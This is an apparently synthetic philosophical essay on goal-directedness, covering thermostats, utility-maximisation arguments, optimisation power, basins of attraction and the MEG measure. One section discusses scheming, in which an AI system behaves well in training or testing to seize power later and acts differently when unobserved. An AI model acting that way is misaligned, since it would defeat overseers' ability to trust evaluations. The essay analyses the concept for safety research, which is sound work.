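# Do graded measures of goal-directedness answer the triviality objection?

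## The triviality objection and what a graded answer must do

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Biologists apply the notion to animals, and engineers apply it to control devices. AI safety researchers rely on it heavily because many of their worries concern systems that pursue an outcome nobody intended. Using the notion rigorously requires saying what it is to have a goal. A natural answer is that a system has a goal when it compares the world with an internal standard and the result drives its behaviour. The triviality objection is that so many systems meet this kind of definition, including the usual example of a household thermostat, that meeting it tells us nothing of interest.

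A thermostat's setpoint is the temperature it works to maintain, say 20 °C. Its comparator registers the difference between the setpoint and the current temperature. In older units, the comparator is a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact, which starts the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the heater stops. So the thermostat has an internal standard, the setpoint, and an evaluator, the comparator, which controls the heater. It even looks purposeful. If someone opens a window in January, the heater runs for longer, and if someone turns the dial to 23 °C, the thermostat works just as steadily towards that temperature.

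Suppose a researcher reports finding a goal in a trained neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted by training, not from rules that someone wrote). If a thermostat has a goal in the same sense, the finding is not very interesting. A common reply is that goal-directedness comes in degrees and thermostats merely score low. How well this reply works depends on which of two triviality objections it has to answer. The universal objection is that everything has a goal. The low-bar objection is that the definition excludes some things, such as stones, but includes far too many simple devices.

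### Every behaviour maximises something

The universal form uses two terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is relative to a supposed goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) imagine a mouse for which reaching the cheese counts +1 and missing it counts −1. A policy is a system's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. For example, the mouse might go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A system maximises expected utility if no other policy would bring it more utility on average.

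That condition turns out to be very easy to meet. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes an arbitrary policy and builds a utility function to suit it. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for an action, and set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step and any policy that departs from it earns less, so it is optimal under U. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and a table filled with random actions. In a related result from economics, Zambrano (2005) had shown that an observer who sees only a sequence of actions, and doesn't know the agent's payoffs or beliefs, can fit any sequence to some maximiser.

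This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Shah explains that most of the axioms concern gambles, and an observer who watches a policy unfold in a world without chance sees no gambles. The only remaining requirement is transitivity (whoever ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C), and a ranking that puts whatever happened on top satisfies it. This argument works only if whole histories count as outcomes. If only snapshots of the world count, the claim that a system maximises utility is more informative, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would take that form.

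So "it maximises a utility function" cannot define having a goal. Shah's conclusion from this about AI risk is more contested, and Grace (2021) tries to rebut it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it overlooks usefulness. Every object maximises some function, but only some are *usefully* modelled as maximisers, and on this view that usefulness signals a goal. Because such a model can be more or less useful, this view allows for degrees of goal-directedness.

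An obvious repair that doesn't involve degrees is to rule out utility functions that merely restate the policy. Shah comes close to this when he concedes that a system maximising an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a system to represent it explicitly. This excludes the twitching robot, but the thermostat still qualifies, or very nearly does. Its setpoint is explicit and extremely simple, and it concerns the temperature of the room rather than the history of the thermostat's own switching. One could still exclude the thermostat because it calculates no expectations, but that is a weak basis for distinguishing it from a mind.

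### The low bar

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) deliberately ascribes beliefs and a goal to a thermostat. The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy credits it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

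McCarthy admitted that nobody needs such talk to understand thermostats and that he defended it "partly as a provocation". He did have criteria, though. The ascribed beliefs should be consistent, they should arise from observation, and they should lead to action that serves the ascribed goal. He also preferred the most economical ascription that accounts for the behaviour, and for that reason he gave stones no beliefs at all. This separates him from Shah's construction, which fits a stone as well as it fits anything. He saw some practical return too. The description in terms of beliefs stays the same across thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, and it helps in finding faults: when the upstairs of his house grew too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold or the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. (Neither was. A valve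 had stuck.)

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) treats "the thermostat perceives changes in the temperature" as a metaphor that we find natural because tools are extensions of our purposes, and he thinks nothing follows from it. He also argues that if having the right inputs and outputs, with a program in between, were enough for cognition, many plainly noncognitive subsystems would count as cognitive. This is the low-bar form of the objection. Searle was writing about belief and understanding, but his argument also applies to goals, since McCarthy ascribes beliefs and a goal to the thermostat together. Searle later told a comic version of the dispute, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), in which he asks McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat has and McCarthy lists the three.

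McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) gives an early version of the graded reply. McCarthy denies that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He ascribes beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is *best expressed* that way. This is sometimes true of a thermostat, as when an adult tells a child that holding a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compares including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to deal with the empty set or a set of one thing, but a theory of number would be worse without 0 and 1.

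The analogy is good, and it shows how a scale can have a trivial case at the bottom and still be far from trivial higher up. But it does not answer Searle, who had already granted that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He thinks the programmed computer has no understanding at all. Someone can accept that understanding comes in degrees and still deny that a given machine is on the scale.

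A defender of the yes-or-no definition might add a requirement that a system with a goal choose among several means, or that it look ahead. But a climate controller that can heat, cool or open a vent chooses among several means, and one that learns how long a house takes to warm up, and starts the boiler early, looks ahead. Adding enough requirements would probably exclude every gadget anyone thinks of, but by then the requirements would be chosen to exclude those gadgets, and they would need some further justification.

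### Why the objection matters for scheming

The triviality objection is urgent because of scheming, where an AI system behaves as wanted in training or testing as part of a strategy to gain power later. The fullest treatment of the idea is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer in his sense meets three conditions that a thermostat comes nowhere near meeting: it understands that it is in training, it cares about something beyond the stretch of activity on which training scores it, and it performs well because doing so helps it get power afterwards.

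An argument from "this network has a goal" to "so it may scheme" needs a demanding sense of "goal". If the evidence only shows that the network has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does, the argument equivocates between the two senses.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a related point in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were answering an argument, discussed by Carlsmith, that runs roughly as follows. Training rewards good behaviour, and far more goals would lead a capable network to behave well in training for the sake of later power than for other reasons, so training has many more ways of producing a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied in part that the same style of counting would predict that networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which they mostly do not. They also attacked the view of goals behind the count, goal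 realism, on which a trained network may contain a goal as an internal fact over and above its patterns of behaviour. They favour goal reductionism, on which talk of a network's goals only summarises those patterns. If they are right, the network has no separate goal for training to leave undetermined, and so there is nothing of the required kind to count.

The thermostat is a clear example of an internal goal in the realist's sense, because its dial is a physical part and turning it changes what the device works towards while everything else stays the same. But it doesn't help the realist show that a large network has anything comparable, which is an empirical question. The reductionist has a different difficulty. A policy of behaving well whenever a test seems likely, and seizing control when it does not, is itself a pattern of behaviour. Reductionism removes one reason to expect schemers,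 but it remains quite possible that one exists, and good behaviour in tests would not rule it out.

### Degrees in place of a yes or no

The graded reply is that both sides should stop treating "has a goal" as a yes-or-no matter. A graded measure gives each system a score, usually by comparing it with a baseline behaviour or spread of outcomes. For the mouse, the baseline is turning left or right on the toss of a coin. Scores are often in bits or nats, units of information that differ only in the base of the logarithm. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, so one bit is about 0.69 nats. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, someone who supposes that it wants cheese predicts each left-or-right turn with certainty, while a guesser has one chance in two. This is an improvement of one bit, or about 0.69 nats, which is the score MacDermott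 and colleagues give such a mouse.

The strongest form of the reply compares goal-directedness to mass. Everything on a kitchen shelf has mass, but it is still informative to say how much each thing has. The triviality objection attacks only the bare claim that a system has a goal, which a defender of degrees can give up without loss. The thermostat's small positive score even explains why people disagree about it, since McCarthy is right that there is something to describe, though Searle is right that there is almost nothing. The lack of a sharp line doesn't count against a scale either, as Daniel Dennett has argued at length. And a claim about a system's goal can turn out to be wrong, because a supposed goal that predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance gets no credit, however good the story that goes with it.

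Much of this is persuasive, but it describes what a good measure would do, and a particular measure might not do it. Three tests follow from the objections above.

The zero test is that some systems must score zero or close to it. Otherwise the universal form of the objection returns, with every system scoring high instead of every system qualifying as goal-directed. Any measure that works by prediction faces this problem. The twitching robot scores perfectly against the utility function Shah tailors to it, because that function predicts every twitch. A measure therefore has to limit which candidate goals it considers or penalize complicated ones, and it needs a reason for doing so other than that it gives the robot a low score.

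A measure passes the order test if its ranking of systems does not depend on arbitrary choices. The scores may change, as temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, as long as the order stays the same. More exactly, if s(x, c) is the score of system x under choice c, then the sign of s(x, c) − s(y, c) should be the same for all choices c among which nobody has grounds to prefer one. Whether the cheese counts for one point or two is such a choice. Where to draw the thermostat's boundary is a harder case, since it could include only the strip and dial, or the furnace as well.

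Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give reason to doubt that anything passes. They argue that a verdict on a system's agency (its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal) always depends on prior commitments about where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call the choice of these commitments arbitrary. A broken thermostat that can only output 20 °C fits the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. A reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy scores the same. Their argument is philosophical, and they say that a formal proof is still to come. They also mention that one could select the commitments by how well the resulting description predicts or explains. If that works, some of the choices are not arbitrary,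 but the defender of a graded measure has to show this for each choice.

A measure could pass both of these tests and still be useless. It must also pass the meaning test, which requires that some range of scores matter for the purpose at hand. Doctors know what tends to accompany a body temperature of 39 °C and what to do about it, even if they cannot name the exact point at which a fever begins. For scheming, we would similarly need to know that systems in some range of scores tend to care about what happens after training ends, or to behave differently when they believe they are unobserved. We cannot learn this from a ranking that puts a language model above a thermostat, just as a doctor cannot learn whether either of two patients is ill from knowing only that one is warmer.

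## Optimisation power and basins of attraction

One way to grade goal-directedness is to ask how unlikely a system's results would have been by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about risks from AI, proposed a measure of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that the system achieved, count the outcomes at least as good as that one (itself included), and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target that the system hit. The optimisation power, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction:

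OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes).

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and reaching the best scores 3. An outcome that chance would match once in a trillion tries scores only about 40 bits. Yudkowsky points out that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to match a play by Shakespeare.

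The formula needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from best to worst without specifying how much better one is than another. It also needs a way to count outcomes or, if there are infinitely many, a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of outcomes much as area assigns sizes to regions of a map.

The score depends only on the result, not on the search that produced it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a range of many hills. If the peaks are equally rare, both climbers score the same, although the second has the harder search. Yudkowsky replied that effort is a separate matter, because a problem that is easy for one kind of search can be hard for another. He also reserved "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across many domains, so he was not claiming that a high score in one domain shows that a system has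 a mind.

### Defaults and utilities

Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. A more general version uses a default distribution, which gives each outcome the probability it would have if the system did nothing or took some standard action. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so 2 bits means one chance in four. For an action with uncertain results, the score is the average over its possible results.

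This average isn't zero for a system that makes no difference. Suppose there are eight outcomes, equally likely by default, and the system has no effect on which one occurs. It scores 3 bits for the best outcome, 2 bits for the second best, and progressively less down to 0 for the worst, which averages about 1.09 bits. The measure passes the zero test only if one subtracts the average expected by chance, a simple step that is easy to forget when quoting a raw figure.

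An ordering also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes seems a greater achievement if it is almost as good as the best than if it barely beats the worst. A utility function contains this information, but its scale and zero point are arbitrary, so a score that uses utilities should stay the same when someone doubles them all or adds five to each. One proposal converts utilities into probabilities proportional to 2^u(x) and uses those to count bits. It fails this test because the extra bits that one action has over another equal its extra expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

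A more careful variant measures every utility from the worst outcome and calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one contributes 3 of the 6 points, a share of one half, so reaching it scores 1 bit. Adding a zero-probability outcome worth −1,000 changes the point from which utilities are measured. The original four are now worth 1,000 to 1,003, and the share of the best falls to 1,003/4,006, or about a quarter. The score rises from 1 bit to almost 2, although nothing about the system or its prospects has changed.

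We can avoid this by asking how often the default would bring at least as much utility as the action brings on average. Impossible outcomes then no longer affect the score. If default utilities follow a bell curve and the action brings one standard deviation more than the mean, the chance is about 0.16 and the score about 2.7 bits. But suppose the default is to do nothing while holding a free lottery ticket with one chance in 1,024 of a prize worth 1. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 1/1,024, and only winning brings at least that much, so the chance is also 1/1,024 and doing nothing scores 10 bits. The version with an ordering and a default distribution, corrected for chance, looks like the most dependable of the family.

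### Inferring the ordering from the behaviour

People can say what they want, and an observer can then check how well they get it. For a tree, a thermostat or a neural network, the observer usually has to infer a preference ordering from the system's behaviour and then use it to score the same behaviour. As with Shah's construction, every system gets the maximum score if the ordering ranks whatever happened highest.

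Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. If a mind wanted precisely that sequence, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power, since only one of the 2³⁰ possible sequences would do. Yudkowsky saw that we need a reason to deny that any mind wanted it. He proposes that a claim about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten the description of what happens by more bits than it takes to state the claim. Naming a sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, which is as many as the supposed goal removes from the description, so there is no overall reduction. If the same sequence came up again, we could predict the second run from the goal without using more bits, and the description would be shorter overall.

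This deals with a robot that twitches irregularly, because an observer would have to list every twitch, but not with systems that keep repeating something simple. After a few trials with a ball in a valley, "it wants to be at the bottom" is a short message that predicts the next thousand trials. Yudkowsky adds a condition for such cases, that no better mechanical description is available, but then the verdict no longer depends on the number of bits.

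Even with the right ordering, a high score need not be evidence of a goal. A commenter on the same post objected that the measure resembles a p-value, since it uses the chance of doing *at least* this well. Suppose we know that any optimiser in some situation would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. To interpret a score, we need to know how systems with goals of the relevant kind would perform, which is close to what the meaning test requires.

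### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint drops both the preference ordering and the idea of a separate agent acting on the world. He considers a whole physical system, including both whatever does the optimising and whatever is optimised. It is an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, despite disturbances along the way. The larger set is the basin of attraction. Flint takes this idea from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, where the target set is called an attractor.

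Flint's opening example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, later steps correct for the change and the program still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Similarly, a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint will replace a wall the day after someone removes it. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, and although its final shape will be different, the target set includes full-grown trees of every shape. But a satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit, and moving one billiard ball changes where the balls come to rest, so Flint counts neither the satellite nor the billiard balls as an optimising system.

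A ball in a valley does count. Flint compares it with the same system plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Without the robot, a barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a sufficiently intelligent robot would move the ball over it. He imagines a series of systems between these two and concludes that they differ in degree, with those at the robot's end more robust.

He compares systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimises from what it optimises. We can do this for the robot and the ball, but not for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a new target without making it less effective. Changing a few cells of the robot's memory would do this, but no comparable change would make the ball roll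 somewhere else. The tree is an intermediate case, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

These dimensions don't combine into a single score, and even robustness alone can be hard to rank. The robot copes with barriers but adds new ways to fail. One wrong sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point, whereas few microscopic changes would keep a lone ball from rolling down. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on how much weight barriers get compared with memory errors. Flint chooses to give barriers more weight, which is sensible for most purposes.

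### Two definitions, one number

Flint contrasts his approach with Yudkowsky's: he looks mainly at robustness, and Yudkowsky at the improbability of the final state. Yet if we count every state equally, both approaches lead to the same number. Let B be the basin and T the target set inside it, with |B| and |T| states. Treat B as the set of possible outcomes, and rank all the states in T as equally good and all the others as equally bad. A system that ends up in T has reached an outcome that |T| states match and none beats, so

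OP = −log₂(|T| ÷ |B|) = log₂(|B| ÷ |T|).

A ball that can start at any of 1,024 places in a valley and rolls to the single lowest one scores 10 bits, while a thermostat that brings a room from anywhere in a 32-degree range to within a degree of its setpoint scores only 4. A stone that stays a stone has a basin no larger than its target set, so it scores log₂ 1 = 0. The measure therefore passes the zero test for stones, but it can rank a ball above a thermostat.

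The equation holds only if the basin is the whole set of outcomes. If the score is measured against a wider set with |Ω| states, it gains log₂(|Ω| ÷ |B|) bits, which reflect how special the starting conditions were. Flint notes that nearly all arrangements of the atoms in a sealed region of soil and air would be a hazy gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. A full-grown tree that did nothing for a year would score a vast number of bits against the set of all these arrangements, because it was already a tree at the start.

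The score also depends surprisingly little on robustness. Suppose the state of the valley includes a barrier, which is either absent or in one of three positions, and each position cuts off half of the 1,024 places from the bottom. With a robot that can overcome every barrier, all 4 × 1,024 states lead to the bottom. The target set has 4 states, one for each arrangement of the barrier, so the score is still 10 bits. Without the robot, 1,024 + 3 × 512 = 2,560 states lead to the bottom, and the score is log₂(2,560 ÷ 4) ≈ 9.3 bits. An intelligent robot therefore scores only about 0.7 bits more than gravity. We could widen the gap by adding obstacles that stop the ball almost everywhere, but then the size of the gap would depend on how many obstacles we chose to include.

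### Drawing the boundaries

Flint's definition also doesn't specify which sets to use. Billiards are supposed to be a clear negative case, because a nudge changes where the balls come to rest. But if the target set contains every state in which all the balls are at rest, friction takes the table into that set from almost any state of motion, even if something nudges the balls along the way. If trees of every shape can share a target set, it is hard to see why every arrangement of resting balls can't share one too.

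One reply is that we discover basins. Flint says that we find optimising systems rather than design them. The laws by which a system changes and a target set together determine the basin, which is the set of all states that lead to the target. We could also require the target set to be the smallest one that survives disturbances. This removes much of the freedom, though it seems to count the billiard table as an optimising system. We would still have to choose which variables describe the state and how to measure the size of a set.

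Both of these choices can greatly affect the score. Suppose a ball starts anywhere within a distance of 1 from the bottom of a curved valley, whose height at distance x is x², and ends within 1/16 of the bottom. If we measure the sets by distance, the score is 4 bits. If we measure them by height, the target is 1/256 of the range and the score is 8 bits. In a second valley, with straight sides whose height at distance x is x, the ball ends within 1/32 of the bottom and scores 5 bits either way. The second ball therefore scores higher than the first by distance but lower by height. Unless there is a reason to prefer one scale, the measure fails the order test.

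Physics has a standard measure for sets of states, but using it makes the problem worse. By Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, a set of states keeps the same volume as a closed system evolves, provided each state specifies the position and momentum of every particle. No closed system could therefore carry a large basin into a smaller target set. The ball settles at the bottom only because friction passes its energy to the molecules of the ground and the air, and we leave those molecules out when we count states.

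Yudkowsky makes a related point about a switch whose unknown position will decide whether the world is saved. Forcing it to the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires this entropy to move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Forcing the switch is still optimisation, because we care about the switch and not about the photon. So the score depends on which variables somebody cares about, and we can't assume an answer to that when we are trying to find out whether a system cares about anything.

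*Defining optimization*, by the agent theory research group Dovetail, discusses the extreme case, in which the supposed target is exactly what happened. Dovetail doesn't see this as a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to clarify the matter. Flint's robustness requirement partly answers it, since a billiard table doesn't return to one exact arrangement after a nudge. But the table also shows that a system without such precision can still meet the requirement if the target is broad enough.

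### Balls, bottle caps and livers

Whatever sets we choose, a ball in a valley will probably qualify on any definition of this kind. Flint accepts this and says that the ball shows only a weak degree of optimisation. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* says that the group tends to "bite this bullet" and count attractors as optimisers, while calling agents the more interesting class. The group's page *Optimization* lists several measures of strength, including how far a system moves up an ordering, how many bits this amounts to, and how robust and retargetable the system is. It uses "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, so its figures are not directly comparable with Yudkowsky's. The page also says that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about the changes. This seems right, but none of the listed measures tracks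 whether a system is trying.

In a critical review published with Flint's essay, the reviewer suggests that the definition should also require learning. An agent that learns can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without this condition, the reviewer argues, the "risks from optimisation" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from those needed for AI. The reviewer also finds the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that reaches the target from everywhere in the basin will still reach it after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. Requiring learning would exclude the ball and the simplest thermostats, but the distinction would then depend mainly on learning rather than on the size of the basin.

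Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) raises a different problem, for definitions on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap counts as an optimiser on these definitions, because it keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, yet it is only a rigid object. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's own view can exclude the cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description. He therefore adds the example of his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. He would earn nothing without his liver, but it would be absurd to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

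Flint's definition easily excludes the cap, because the basin and the target set are both the set of states with the water inside the bottle. A molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return. About the liver, Flint says that a person earning money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This answer is reasonable for livers but less satisfying for neural networks, where people want to know whether the network itself is driving towards an outcome, or only the network together with the company that runs it.

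Filan would prefer a definition that refers to a system's internal workings. Ideally, one could apply it to a program's source code without running the program, since one reason for wanting a definition is to avoid running dangerous programs. In a later review of his own post, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

A comment on the post suggests a graded answer, using the example of a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including many in which someone is trying to remove it. The contrast is persuasive, but it again requires a way of counting circumstances. If we weight them by how often they occur, a boulder may be better at staying where it is than any person.

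Comparing a system with its absence can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing Go well and trying to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would raise his side's chances of winning, yet he is not optimising to lose. The measure of optimisation power in this case also depends heavily on the default distribution. If the default is Filan's absence, a win is nearly certain anyway and scores almost no bits, but if the default is random legal moves, the same win could score many.

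Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. Someone who replied to his post suggests that the player's goal may be to win *by himself*, and adds that observers should attribute only simple goals.

### Marbles and pendulums in the philosophy of biology

Philosophers of biology had much the same argument decades earlier. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts work together, and he identified two signs of this. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances that could keep it from the goal. His standard example was the water in human blood. When the blood's water content departs from about 90%, the kidneys and muscles adjust how fast they remove or release water until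 the balance returns.

But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any side and returns after a push, as does a pendulum with some friction. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau quotes Nagel's admission that without a further condition the label "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and so would be superfluous. Bedau rejects the condition that people must take an interest in the state the system returns to, because undiscovered organisms have goals in which nobody takes an interest, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

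Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau tries several readings of it. If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature qualifies. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum no longer qualifies, but neither do the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately.

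In his last version, Nagel requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. He had in mind the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects it, the spread of the arms and the speed of the engine are no longer related. Bedau answers that if someone smashes the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the bottom either. He concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

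The participants assumed that, a few hard cases aside, they already knew which things were goal-directed, and they tested their definitions against those judgements. Okasha questions this assumption. If we partly project goals onto nature, as Okasha thinks we might, the marble is weaker evidence against a definition than Bedau supposes. But this doesn't help someone who wants to find out whether a network in fact has a goal.

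Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, gave up the search for a definition and tried to measure Nagel's two properties. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R),

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N the number of all moves, and R the chance that a random move would be towards the goal. Random movement gives 0, and moving towards the goal every time gives 1. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and take 1 divided by its slope. A system that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, and one whose path grows by two metres for every extra metre of starting distance scores 0.5.

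Lee and McShea applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel towards a higher concentration of a chemical that attracts them. Persistence was mostly around 0.04, so about 52% of the moves were in the right direction. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where along the channel they drew the finishing line. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid, and repeated this 40 times. At moderate distances, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 and plasticity was 0.18. The person was therefore more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. Lee and McShea warn against reading much into the comparison because the set-ups were so different, but they conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components.

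The formulas also apply to a marble in a bowl of treacle. The marble slides straight to the bottom without overshooting, so every move is in the right direction and the path is exactly as long as the starting distance. It scores a perfect 1 on both measures, above the bacteria and the person. Lee and McShea intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they explicitly propose no cut-off for counting as goal-directed, so the marble's score is not an objection to their project. But it does mean that we cannot use their scores to identify which systems are goal-directed.

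Measures based on success also face what Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls the problem of failure. A cat crouching at a mousehole may well be after a mouse even if none appears and it catches nothing. A basin of attraction already includes what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out, but this doesn't settle what it was waiting for, since it would also have gone for a bowl of cream. It might also have abandoned the mouse if its owner had offered it salmon at that moment. Adding "unless something gets in the way" to the claim that it would have chased the mouse makes the claim true of everything. Similarly, a scheming network may so far have achieved exactly what an honest one has.

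## Entropy-based scores: how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour

We can also grade goal-directedness by how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does, even if the system isn't very good at reaching it. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. MacDermott and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) built on this idea with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's choices than the assumption that it chooses at random.

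### From a goal to a prediction

The calculation starts from a causal model, which consists of the relevant variables, an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and the probabilities. The mouse needs three variables: which side the cheese is on (left or right with equal probability), which way the mouse turns, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer then picks a decision variable, here the turn, and a target variable, here getting the cheese. The hypothesis is that the mouse chooses its turn to maximise a utility function of the target, such as the earlier +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

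We can't predict what an imperfect agent will do from its utility function alone. If only perfect behaviour fitted the hypothesis, a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take, for each level of expected utility the mouse could attain, the most random policy that reaches it. They measure randomness by entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. They choose the most random policy so as to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For example, a mouse can get the cheese 80% of the time by going to it with probability 0.8 on either side, or by always going to it when it is on the left and with probability 0.6 when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second only 0.34, so the first represents this level of success.

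The next step is to find which of these representative policies best predicts what the system actually does. The last step is to subtract the accuracy of a uniformly random guess. In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 ÷ |D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, and Π_U contains the most random policy or policies for each attainable level of the utility function U. The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D are the variables that directly influence a decision, such as the position of the cheese, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows π.

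For a single decision, the most random policies have a simple form. Write u(d, s) for the expected utility of option d in situation s. Then

π′(d | s) = exp(β·u(d, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β·u(d′, s)),

where the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best option more and more reliably.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, setting β = ln 2 gives the best possible prediction, a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, β is infinite and MEG is the 0.69 nats given earlier.

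A mouse that always turns left scores 0 on MEG. Its behaviour is completely predictable, but supposing that it wants cheese does not help predict it, because the mouse finds the cheese only half the time. Regular behaviour is therefore not enough for a high MEG score.

Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that a level of performance is accidental. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

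When the goal is unknown, as it often is, the observer calculates MEG for every utility function in some class and takes the highest score. If the class contains every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

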